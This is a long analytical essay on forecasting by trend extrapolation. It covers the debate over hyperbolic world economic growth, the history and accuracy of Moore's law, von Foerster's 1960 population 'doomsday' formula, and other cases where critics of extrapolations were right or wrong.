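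He accepts that growth accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend does. He also criticises Kremer's model. It may no longer produce hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from newer data, and it probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

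The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, provisionally accepted that the population data for 1 to 1500 are too poor to use. If the estimate for the year 1 is off by a factor of 1.5, the apparent acceleration after it can disappear. But Christiano argued that this removes only part of the evidence. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are best, and three steady rates fit those centuries badly. A model with three rates also has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of steady rates. That is reasonable, but it is very hard to test a model whose transition can take any shape.

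In his own test on population before 1700, Garfinkel reported a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5 for the exponent, the counterpart of Roodman's B. The interval includes zero, so he could not rule out steady exponential growth. But an exponent of 0.5 would mean strong acceleration, so he could not rule out a curve much like Roodman's either.

Roodman's reply concerned what it means for a curve to fit. Any model of output over time has the form

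output = f(t) + e

where f is the curve and e is the error, the part that the curve leaves unexplained. If e can be anything, then every curve fits perfectly, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline. A real test has to say what the errors should look like. Usually they should average zero, and one error should tell you nothing about the next. Suppose an S-curve for population goes flat in 1950 while the actual population keeps rising. Every later error is then positive, and that pattern shows that the curve is wrong, however small the errors are at first.

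Kremer checked his errors in this way, and Roodman complained that Garfinkel and most other writers on the subject had not. Roodman's own equation does poorly by the same standard, with a run of high results in the nineteenth century and low ones since 1990. He acknowledges this and finds it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes.

He also objected that Garfinkel mainly targeted a growth rate exactly proportional to size, or B = 1, whereas any B above zero leads to infinity. Rejecting Kremer's exponent therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, and neither does replacing the hyperbola with Hanson's modes. If each mode is about 150 times faster than the last, one that doubles output every two weeks would give way to one that doubles it every two hours or so. A continuing series of such jumps would reach infinity within a finite time, though a single jump would not.

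### Whether growth has already peaked

According to a passage quoted in the comments on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, the slowdown since the 1960s may mean that peak growth is behind us. The argument is that, in the past, growth almost always sped up over three doublings of output. In 1955 output grew by a little under 6 percent. Output has doubled about four times since then, but growth has fallen by almost half.

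Those figures come from DeLong's series. The decline is smaller in Roodman's series and the World Bank's, from 5.0 percent a year in the 1960s to 3.2 percent since 2010, with about three doublings in between. Growth still fell, though, when the hyperbola requires it to rise. On Roodman's fitted curve, growth rises from about 2 percent in 1965, well below the actual rate, to 6.5 percent in 2019, well above it.

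Kremer's mechanism offers an explanation, because it depends on richer societies having more people, and that link has broken. Roodman notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved, and Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* dates the break to about 1880. AI Impacts adds that if growth depends on the number of people, output could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without a radical change in birth rates.

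Roodman counters that growth has slowed before and then picked up again. Someone in the year 500 who looked back over three centuries without growth could also have concluded that growth had peaked. But output in his series did not double once in the first millennium, while it has doubled about three times during the present slowdown. If growth depends on the size of the economy, as it does in the hyperbolic model, then doublings are a better measure of a pause than years, and this pause is by far the longest on record. The data for it are also far better. I would not call the peak established, since a new source of growth could still appear, but the present slowdown deserves more weight than the ancient and medieval pauses.

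### What survives a change of curve

The next table extends several curves from 2025. In the first row, world growth settles at 2.5 percent a year or less, which is the conventional expectation that Roodman set out to challenge. The Hanson rows assume that no new growth mode arrives.

| Curve | Output in 2050 (2025 = 1) | Output in 2100 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2.5 percent a year | 1.9 | 6.4 |
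| Growth at the 2000–2025 pace | 2.3 | 12 |
| Hanson's plain sum | 3.2 | 32 |
| Hanson's gradual version | 4.5 | 150 |
| Hyperbola with B = 0.55, starting from recent growth | 3.1 | no value (infinite around 2080) |
| Roodman's fitted hyperbola | no value (infinite in 2047) | no value |

Even if growth follows a hyperbola, the outcome could be good or bad. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed to almost nothing. He therefore interprets the curve's rise to infinity as a sign that the system is unstable, and thinks output could spike or plunge.

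Every curve with any support in the record shows that world output has not grown at a single steady rate. Roodman's statistical test rejects constant exponential growth, and Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution. Growth is now about ten times as fast as it was between 1500 and 1820, so its steadiness over the past century or so is not enough reason to dismiss a forecast of much faster growth.

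The case for expecting another acceleration is weaker. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, argues that replacing the hyperbola with Hanson's modes would still leave a good chance of explosive growth this century, though it admits that the modes need not follow a pattern. That argument seems right for a series of modes. It doesn't apply to the view that growth has peaked, or to Garfinkel's single transition, because one event is almost no evidence of how often such events occur.

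None of the forecast dates is reliable, because they run from 1963 to 2162 and move by decades when someone redefines a mode, adds twenty years of data or starts from the current growth rate instead of the fitted one. The speed of a future acceleration is almost as uncertain, since the next doubling time ranges from nine days to four years in Hanson's two versions. This history is a reason to take a large acceleration seriously, but a forecaster would need evidence about its cause to say that one is coming, or when.

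## Moore's law: the forecasts compared with the transistor counts

Computer chips have several published forecasts that could later be checked, while world output has few. Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, began in 1965 as a forecast of a specific number by a specific date. Gordon Moore returned to it repeatedly over the next forty years to check its accuracy.

### The forecast of 1965

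An integrated circuit, or chip, holds transistors (electronic switches), resistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In 1965 chips were new and expensive, and NASA and the US military were the main buyers. The magazine *Electronics* asked Moore, who directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the industry's next ten years.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, based his forecast on the cost per component. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon and the package over more of them, so each one gets cheaper. Past a certain number, so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling every year, and Moore saw no reason for the doubling to stop for at least ten years, which would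 take it to 65,000 in 1975.

Moore's chart had five points. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* lists the Fairchild products that David Laws, a museum curator, matched to them: a single transistor from 1959, then chips with 7 components (1962), probably 18 (1963), 34 (1964) and 58 (1965). Between 1962 and 1965 the count grew 8.3-fold, a doubling time of 0.98 years. Starting from the 1959 transistor gives 1.02 years, so including it barely changes the slope.

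Microprocessor Report (2004) argues that Moore's numbers are inconsistent, since 50 components doubled ten times make 51,200. The mismatch comes from rounding. Moore's line starts at one component in 1959, so it passes through 64 in 1965 and 65,536 in 1975. His figure for 1970, about 1,000 components, is harder to reconcile with the line, which gives 2,048. He took that figure from his estimates of future costs.

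Moore also checked for obvious engineering obstacles to his straight-line extrapolation. Existing techniques could already fit a quarter of a million components on a square inch, so 65,000 would need only a quarter of a square inch. He found no fundamental barrier to making such chips reliably or keeping them cool.

In 1975, Moore compared his 1965 forecast with the chips on sale. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) plots them up to a 16,384-bit memory chip made of charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which hold each bit as a small packet of electric charge. By his way of counting, the chip had about 32,000 components, half the number he had forecast. Component counts had therefore doubled nine times in ten years rather than the ten times he predicted, and the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* also counts nine doublings. This is a very small miss for a forecast that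 extended six years of data by ten more.

The test slightly favored the forecast. Moore had forecast the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost per component, but he checked it against the most complex chip available. He later argued that the two numbers can't differ much, because costs rise so steeply beyond the minimum. The chip closest to the forecast line was also of a type that soon failed as computer memory.

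People also remember this forecast partly because it succeeded, which is a selection effect. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls a 1964 panel of industry executives at which Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments forecast that in about ten years the industry would produce 750 million logic gates a year. Moore thought this was very perceptive at the time, but the forecast turned out to be a huge underestimate. A fair record of extrapolation in the chip industry would include forecasts like Haggerty's.

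### Why the doubling time changed in 1975

In his 1975 review, Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, attributed the growth since 1959 to three factors.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Growth factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32 | 5.0 |
| "Cleverness", mainly less wasted space | about 100 | 6.7 |
| All three multiplied | about 65,000 | 16 |

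Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines to keep getting finer, but he thought the gains from packing components more tightly were running out. The working parts of a CCD memory already lie side by side, and he thought better packing could add at most another factor of four. Since packing had supplied nearly half of the doublings, he roughly halved the rate, to one doubling every two years.

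In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) admits that he rounded the share of progress that came from larger chips and finer lines. It was closer to 60 percent, but he didn't trust the data enough to use that figure. Without the rounding, 9.3 doublings in 16 years would have given him a doubling time of 1.7 years.

He also got the timing wrong. Intel was developing CCD memories with four and sixteen times the capacity, and he expected these to keep the count doubling every year for a while, so his forecast had the slope changing gradually over five years. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from a chip's packaging could erase stored bits. CCDs were especially sensitive to this, so Intel never sold the larger ones as memories, and the slope changed at once. A forecast that assumed doubling every year until 1980 would have included five doublings instead of the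 actual two and a half, making it too high by a factor of 5.7 from then on.

The next table extrapolates from the 1975 chip to 1995 in four ways. For comparison, Moore expected a 64-megabit memory chip to reach the market in 1995 or 1996. Such a chip stores one bit per transistor, so it has about 67 million transistors.

| Assumed growth from 32,768 components in 1975 | Forecast for 1995 | Compared with 67 million |
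|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 34 billion | 500 times too high |
| Every year until 1980, then every two years | 190 million | 2.8 times too high |
| Every 1.7 years | 105 million | 1.6 times too high |
| Every two years | 34 million | half the actual count |

The straight line is by far the least accurate forecast, even though it had fitted sixteen years of data almost perfectly. Moore broke the growth into its causes, which let him see that the slope would change and roughly by how much. But he also "knew too much", as he wrote in 2006, and his inside knowledge of Intel's unreleased products made the forecast worse.

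Moore based some of his extrapolations on nothing more than the past trend. In 1975 he remarked that wafers, the discs of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips, had grown about as fast as the chips and would keep growing. A colleague later pointed out that this implied wafers 57 inches across in 2000. The largest wafers in use when Moore told the story were 300 millimetres across, or about 12 inches. In 1995 he extended the trend in the industry's revenue in the same way. Revenue had been 0.1 percent of gross world product in 1986, and if the trend continued it would reach 1 percent by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. He concluded that revenue growth would have to slow.

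### Where the "18 months" came from

The most quoted version of Moore's law has a doubling time of 18 months, a figure Moore always denied having given. Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, credits it to an Intel colleague, Dave House. According to a recollection quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, House reasoned that the number of transistors was doubling every two years while each transistor was also getting faster, so computer performance would double every 18 months. Microprocessor Report has a different account, in which people took the midpoint between 12 months and 24. Moore's version is more believable because it includes a specific person and a reason.

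The 18-month figure was fairly close as a description of performance, which doubled about every 20 months in Moore's own data for Intel processors from 1971 to 2003. Memory chips doubled about every 18 months, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. In Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, an interview from the 1990s, Moore said that chips had doubled every 18 months "for a while".

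The choice of doubling period makes a large difference over several decades. Microprocessor Report projected transistor counts for 2004 from a starting point of 50 components in 1965. Doubling every 12 months gives 27 trillion transistors, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 24 months 37 million. Intel's processors of that year had between 125 million and 592 million. The 24-month result is less than a third of even the lowest of these counts, though the article calls it "just about right". It is too low because it applies the slower rate to the decade in which counts had almost doubled every year.

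### The two-year rule from 1971 to 2026

A better test of the two-year rule starts with Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, which had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Microprocessors have doubled at about the two-year rate since then, whereas the annual doublings up to 1975 came from other kinds of chip. The forecast for any later year is

transistors = 2,300 × 2^((year − 1971) / 2)

For 2025 the exponent is 54/2 = 27. Twenty-seven doublings multiply the count by 134 million, which gives 309 billion transistors.

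The table compares the rule's predictions with the transistor counts of actual processors. The counts for 1995 and 2015 come from the Computer History Museum, those for 2004 from Microprocessor Report, and the last two from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips.

| Year | Two-year rule | Actual processor | Actual count as a share of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 9.4 million | Intel Pentium, nearly 5 million | 0.5 |
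| 2004 | 213 million | Intel Pentium 4, 125 million | 0.6 |
| 2004 | 213 million | Intel Itanium 2, 592 million | 2.8 |
| 2015 | 9.6 billion | Nvidia graphics chip, over 9 billion | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 309 billion | Nvidia Blackwell, 208 billion | 0.7 |
| 2026 | 437 billion | Nvidia Rubin, 336 billion | 0.8 |

The transistor count grew 90-million-fold in the 54 years between the 4004 and Blackwell, which is a doubling every 2.04 years. The two-year rule would have reached the same count only about a year earlier.

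Blackwell and Rubin, however, each join two large dies (a die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) in one package. One Blackwell die has 104 billion transistors, a third of what the rule gives, which puts it about three years behind. If only single dies are counted, the doubling time since 1971 is 2.12 years. Moore allowed for such designs in 1965, when he wrote that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller parts, each in its own package. But joining two dies doubles the count without making any transistor smaller or cheaper, so the recent points on the chart partly reflect a different kind of progress from the earlier ones.

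What counts as one chip therefore affects the score more than any error in the rule does. Cerebras sells a processor that takes up a whole wafer and has 4 trillion transistors, 13 times the rule's figure for 2025. The starting point also matters, since the same two-year rule applied from Moore's 1975 memory chip gives 1.1 trillion transistors in 2025, five times as many as Blackwell has. The doubling time is a much more robust result than the count for any particular year.

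Moore himself forecast only part of this trend. His 1975 forecast ran only to 1985, when he expected chips with "several million components", and in 2006 he said that he could see only a decade or so ahead. The best forecasts came from people who kept extending the line after each of his had run out.

### Other trends with the same name

In September 2022, according to The Chip Letter, Nvidia's chief executive called Moore's law dead and Intel's called it "alive and well". Such disagreements are hard to settle because people use the term for several quantities that once improved together and no longer do.

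Density, the number of transistors on a given area of silicon, has usually grown more slowly than the number per chip, because chips were also getting larger. Moore said in 2003 that for many years manufacturers shrank the lines on a chip to 0.7 of their previous width every three years. Each step doubled density, because 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half and so each transistor took about half the area. From the mid-1990s each step took about two years. The names of chip generations no longer indicate the size of a chip's features. The Chip Letter reports that on a "5-nanometre" chip the transistor gates repeat every 48 nanometres and the metal lines every 36.

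The cost per transistor fell even faster than counts rose. In Moore's 2003 figures, the average price dropped from about a dollar to a five-millionth of a dollar in 35 years, halving every 19 months. By 2015 the fall had slowed. IEEE Spectrum reported that the cost of a given area of finished silicon had been rising by 10 percent a year while the area per transistor shrank by 25 percent. Each transistor therefore got 17.5 percent cheaper a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825), and its cost halved every 3.6 years. The article warned that the cost might soon begin to rise. Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as transistors doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", so by that definition a rising cost per transistor would break the law even if chips kept gaining transistors on schedule.

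Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, is the clearest case of a trend that stopped. The Semiconductor Digest interview includes a projection, fifteen years ahead, of processors with a billion transistors running at 10 gigahertz. Both figures came from extending the same chart by the same method. Processors from both Intel and its rival AMD had passed a billion transistors by 2010, as projected, but clock speeds have still not reached 10 gigahertz. Intel stopped raising the clock speed of its Pentium 4 processors in 2004, at just under 4 gigahertz, and the fastest desktop processors now run at about 6.

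### Why clock speeds stopped

The two forecasts came apart because Dennard scaling ended. This is the rule, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, that smaller transistors need proportionately less power. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size and cut the voltage by the same proportion. The capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor can switch 1/0.7, or 1.4, times as fast. The power per transistor becomes

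0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) = 0.49

The transistor also takes up 0.49 of its old area. The chip therefore holds twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, and gives off no more heat than before. Moore had noticed in 1965 that a smaller circuit can run faster "for the same power per unit area".

All of this depends on lowering the voltage. Moore recounted in 2003 that the industry had gone from 12 volts to 5, then to about 3, and had kept cutting. He suspected that the limit would be around one volt, but admitted that he had been wrong about many other limits. By then transistors were below 100 nanometres, and current leaked through them even when they were off. To limit this leakage, engineers had to stop making large cuts in voltage.

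If V stays the same, the power per transistor in the next generation is 0.7 × 1 × (1/0.7) = 1. Twice as many transistors fit on the same area, each using as much power as before, so the heat doubles. Even if the clock speed also stays the same, the heat rises by about 40 percent. Manufacturers responded by holding clock speeds nearly constant and using the extra transistors for additional cores, which are separate processors on one chip. More cores speed up only the work that a program can divide among them.

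According to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, single-core performance grew by 52 percent a year until about 2003, then by 23 percent, and from about 2011 by 7 percent. The doubling time went from 20 months to more than three years and then to ten. If Moore's law had been defined in 2003 as faster processors, it would have failed within a few years, even though the trend in transistor counts could have been extended along the same line for two decades.

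### A longer record of computing power

The economist William Nordhaus measured computing by what machines could do for a given cost, which let him include machines without transistors. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he traced performance from people calculating by hand, through mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes, to modern microprocessors. Depending on the measure, performance improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, or 41 to 46 doublings.

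He found that progress was slow in the era of mechanical calculators and became very fast around the Second World War, once machines computed electrically. Rapid growth therefore began before the first chip, and it continued when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and chips replaced separate transistors. This is better evidence for extrapolation than Moore's five points, because the trend outlasted the technologies that had produced it.

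A forecaster in the 1930s who extended the same series from decades of data on mechanical calculators would have vastly underestimated the computers of 1970. Nothing in the earlier figures indicated that growth would speed up. The observer in 1820 who expected world output to keep growing by 0.3 percent a year made a similar error. A straight line from 1975 would instead have produced an overestimate.

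Nordhaus published too early to cover much of the period after Dennard scaling ended. Official price statistics show a slowdown, though he argued that they greatly understate the progress of computers. According to Knowledge (XXG), US prices for computers and related equipment, adjusted for quality and inflation, fell by an average of 16 percent a year between 1959 and 2009 and by 23 percent a year in the late 1990s. The decline later slowed to 2 percent a year.

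### From forecast to target

Moore's law is an awkward precedent for other trends because chipmakers knew about it and tried to make it come true. Moore wrote in 2006 that the industry did not analyse its pace at first. Once companies recognised the pattern, they tried to continue it. From the 1990s, the Semiconductor Industry Association published roadmaps that listed, years in advance, what each generation of chips would require.

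A shared timetable is useful because no company makes a new generation of chips alone. The manufacturer needs printing equipment, materials and design software from other firms, and each of them has to invest before the others have finished. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview in Scientific American, Moore said that people drew up roadmaps for staying "exactly on the curves we have been on" and then tried to get the industry to commit the resources. He also thought the law had helped Japanese competitors. Once they saw that each generation of memory chips held four times as much as the last, they knew what to build next.

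The industry's published target then sped up the trend. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), a chapter of the industry's international roadmap, shows that the 1994 edition had planned for lines to shrink to 0.7 of their width every three years, but the industry did it in about two. According to Moore, a company that kept to the published schedule would only match its competitors, so each one tried to be a little early. The 2001 roadmap adopted the faster pace but was slightly too optimistic. Production data later showed that the newest generation arrived in 2002, a year later than the roadmap had stated.

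After about 1990, Moore's law was more like a schedule that chipmakers kept to than a forecast of events outside their control. Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, said in 2002 that the law was "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into". The whole industry organised itself around the forecast and spent ever more on research to meet it, so the forecast's success is weak evidence that trends continue by themselves.

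Targets can't fully explain the growth in transistor counts, though. The industry wanted higher clock speeds as much as it wanted more transistors, and it didn't get them. It also planned to start printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light as early as 2004, but according to IEEE Spectrum it was still waiting to do so in 2015. Roadmaps can direct money and effort towards a physically possible goal and help suppliers be ready at the same time, but they did not keep chips' operating voltage falling.

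The years before the roadmaps are better evidence about unmanaged trends, because companies had no common timetable, though they were already competing hard and investing heavily. The number of components per chip grew exponentially from 1959 until the early 1990s, with one lasting slowdown, from doubling every year to doubling about every two years. A forecaster in that period would have been right to expect continued exponential growth but wrong to assume a constant doubling time.

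## When critics called an extrapolation absurd, and how often they were right

Component counts kept doubling long after people began to predict the end of Moore's law. Other extrapolations have failed as completely as their critics predicted. The best-known failure is a forecast of world population that included an exact formula, a margin of error and a date.

### The population forecast of 1960

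In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They wrote that world population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle, so numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans were different because they can communicate and cooperate. More people could form stronger coalitions against hunger and other dangers, so growth might speed up as numbers rose. They wrote this as

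growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. Roodman's equation for world output has the same core, with B in place of 1/k. The solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite.

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted the formula's constants to them by least squares. They got K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent. Roodman suspects that they settled on the date first, because once t₀ is fixed, the rest is a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes, which can be done with a slide rule. They chose the day as a joke. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was von Foerster's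 birthday.

The paper offered two reasons to trust the date, both weaker than they seem. The first was that Charlemagne, given the formula and the evidence of his time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But Charlemagne would have needed a curve that the authors chose after seeing another eleven centuries of data. The second was that the extrapolation went only 4 percent beyond the data. That 4 percent is measured in years, and the formula packs far more growth into those years than into earlier ones. On the formula, population had doubled fewer than five times in the whole period before 1958, and it would double three more times by 2020 and then infinitely often in the following seven years.

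The table compares the formula with the United Nations' population estimates. The last two columns give average yearly growth since the row above.

| Year | Formula (billion) | Actual (billion) | Formula's growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
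| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

For 1975, the formula gives 179 billion / (2026.87 − 1975)^0.99, or about 3.6 billion people, which was 12 percent too low. Its estimate was 12 percent too high for 2000 and more than three times the actual population for 2020.

### What the critics said

The paper set off a long argument in *Science*. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two batches of letters in 1961 and a reply from the authors in 1962. The first batch, Robertson, Bond and colleagues' *Doomsday* (1961), appeared in March with the authors' answer. In the second, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, the demographer Ansley Coale wrote that demographers took the paper as a joke, and the authors mocked him in return.

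The quarrel was partly about method, since demographers worked from expected births and deaths, while von Foerster's side thought the model also had to include people's ability to communicate. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports a more specific objection, that the formula neglected practical limits on how fast a human population can grow.

That objection implies that the formula had to fail by about 2007. The formula's yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5 percent in 1960, 5 percent in 2007 and 14 percent in 2020. The highest national birth rates on record are a little over 50 births a year per 1,000 people, so even if nobody died, world population could hardly grow by much more than 5 percent a year. A critic could have worked this out in 1960, but the calculation gives only the latest possible date of failure, and it would have been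 no reason to reject the formula's figure for 1975.

For more than thirty years, the population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby titled his 1987 contribution to *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. According to IBTimes UK, the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. A separate calculation from 1975, described in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018), started from the 1972 population and also arrived at 2026.

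### When and why the formula failed

Later writers disagree by decades about when population left the curve. Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021), in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, put the break in the mid-1960s, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) also dates it to within a few years of the original paper. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the gap became evident in the late 1970s, while IBTimes UK says around 1993 and Yakovenko says after 2000. *Hominid evolution* still reported no clear deviation in 2010.

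Most of this disagreement comes from the choice between growth rates and totals. Lehman and colleagues plotted the growth rate against population size and found that the rate had risen with size for 12,000 years, then abruptly began to fall. The total responds much more slowly, because a population that is ahead of the curve can grow more slowly than the curve for years before the curve catches up. In the table, actual growth drops below the formula's after 1975, but the formula's total overtakes the actual total only in the mid-1990s. *Hominid evolution* found no deviation for a different reason. It had moved the date at which the formula reaches infinity to about 2040, which flattened the curve enough to fit the newer data. Roodman's predicted date for infinite output also moved later when he added recent data.

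The formula failed because people had fewer children. Lehman and colleagues explain that population growth surged in the mid-twentieth century because death rates fell while birth rates barely changed. Then birth rates fell too. Fewer children were dying, so parents no longer needed to have as many, and women had better contraception, more education and more paid work. IBTimes UK puts the world birth rate today at slightly less than half its 1960 level.

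Von Foerster and his colleagues had written that stopping population growth would mean halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult and suggested it would take a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat". Some governments did restrict births, China's above all, but in most countries the birth rate fell without such control. The decline followed the pattern of countries that industrialised early, where birth rates had dropped some decades after death rates did. A critic in 1960 who expected the same elsewhere would have been correct, with sound reasoning and roughly accurate timing.

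Those who expected population to level off sooner did badly. In the 1920s the biologist Raymond Pearl assumed that human numbers must follow an S-curve, although their percentage growth rate was still rising. Lehman and colleagues report that Pearl and others predicted a series of ceilings and that world population passed each one without pause. More recently, *Footprints to singularity* used a model to predict, with 80 percent confidence, that population would peak between 2018 and 2023 at 7.2 to 7.6 billion. The population in 2023 was over 8 billion and still rising. Yakovenko expects a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, but at the recent pace population would reach that number only two or three years after 2023.

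### Predicted ends of Moore's law

Several predictions that Moore's law would end were about optical lithography, which prints a chip's pattern with light. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* traces claims that the method was finished back to 1986, and cites a history by the economist Rebecca Henderson that traces them back to 1977. Chipmakers were still using optical lithography in 2014. They have since adopted extreme ultraviolet light for the finest layers, but they still print most layers with older kinds of light.

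The claims had a real physical basis, because light cannot print details much finer than its own wavelength. The usual rule is

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / lens aperture

where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers and k₁ depends on the rest of the process. With typical values from the early 1980s (0.8, 436 nanometres and 0.35), the smallest feature is about 1,000 nanometres. Engineers later improved all three terms. Values of 0.28, 193 nanometres and 1.35 give 40 nanometres. The formula was right throughout, but anyone who treated its inputs as fixed predicted the end decades too early.

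By the mid-1990s, people doubted Moore's Law on financial as well as physical grounds. Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated* looks back at a 1996 article by the industry analyst G. D. Hutcheson and his father. New factories then cost over a billion dollars (Intel was spending $1.1 billion on one in Oregon and $1.3 billion on another in Arizona), and transistor densities seemed close to their theoretical limits. Many people took the cost of the factories as a sign that serious technical barriers were near. Chipmakers still build factories, which now cost about ten times as much, because the decision depends on whether a factory's sales cover its cost.

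Another worry, from around 2004, concerned yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Yields had been falling with each new generation, and the pessimists, who were also extrapolating, expected them to become hopelessly low. Five generations later, yields were good. A panellist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering said the pessimists had assumed that chips would gain layers faster than they did and had missed a fall in the number of defects per layer.

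One critic from inside the industry was right. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, showed a chart of processors' heat output per unit area climbing towards that of a nuclear reactor and a rocket nozzle. Three years later Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, still forecast 30-gigahertz processors by 2010, but clock speeds stopped rising at under 4 gigahertz because of heat.

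### Solar power and birth rates

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Astral Codex Ten uses a chart by the researcher A. E. Hoekstra that compares the forecasts in successive editions with the solar power that countries later installed. The IEA repeatedly forecast that yearly installations would level off or even fall slightly, but they kept growing at about the same rate. If installations double every three years, a forecast that holds them flat is too low by a factor of eight after nine years.

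In the IEA's defence, its scenarios depend on stated assumptions about government policy, and the agency does not present them as forecasts. But errors that are always in the same direction suggest a faulty assumption, which the agency could have corrected after the first few years.

The UN has repeatedly expected declines in birth rates to slow, but they have usually continued at the same pace. Astral Codex Ten notes that South Korea's decline may have ended recently, while Colombia's and Chile's continue. Resilience's *Peak Population Projections* (2024) finds that the UN's assumptions about future fertility don't match the current decline. Its own curve fits, which it calls embarrassingly crude, suggest that world population could peak as early as 2033 or 2042.

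A birth rate cannot fall below zero, so every decline has to end. That argument was as sound as the argument against population growing forever, but it was almost useless for forecasting the next ten years. A team from Wharton made the same mistake with AI in early 2026, when it fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and the next model landed well above the curve.

### Air speed and nuclear power

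The official air speed record rose from 755 kilometres an hour in 1939 to about 3,530 in 1976, doubling every 17 years. The record has stood since then, though at that pace it would now be about 28,000 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Astral Codex Ten attributes the long rise to three or four successive types of engine, each improving until it reached its limits and a better type replaced it. The last type reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for another.

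Cost also held back nuclear power. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104 that year. The forecasts assumed that electricity use would keep doubling about every ten years, as it had for decades. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand grew much more slowly, and reactors took longer to build and cost far more than planned. The energy analyst Amory Lovins correctly argued in 1976 that large power stations would be too expensive and that demand would fall well short of the forecasts.

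### The cases side by side

| Trend | Who expected it to stop | Ground | Who proved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population, 1920s | Raymond Pearl | All populations level off at a ceiling | Extrapolators, for at least 40 years |
| World population to infinity in 2026 | Letter writers in *Science*, 1961 | A joke; populations cannot increase that fast | Critics, though the formula did well until the 1990s |
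| Finer printing with light | Forecasters in 1977 and 1986 | Physical limit of optical lithography | Extrapolators |
| Components per chip, mid-1990s | Doubters in the chip industry | Factory costs; limits on density | Extrapolators |
| Components per chip, about 2004 | Analysts of chip yields | Fewer working chips in each generation | Extrapolators |
| Clock speeds to 30 gigahertz | Fred Pollack, 1999 | Heat per unit area | Critic |
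| Solar installations | IEA outlooks | Assumed levelling off | Extrapolators |
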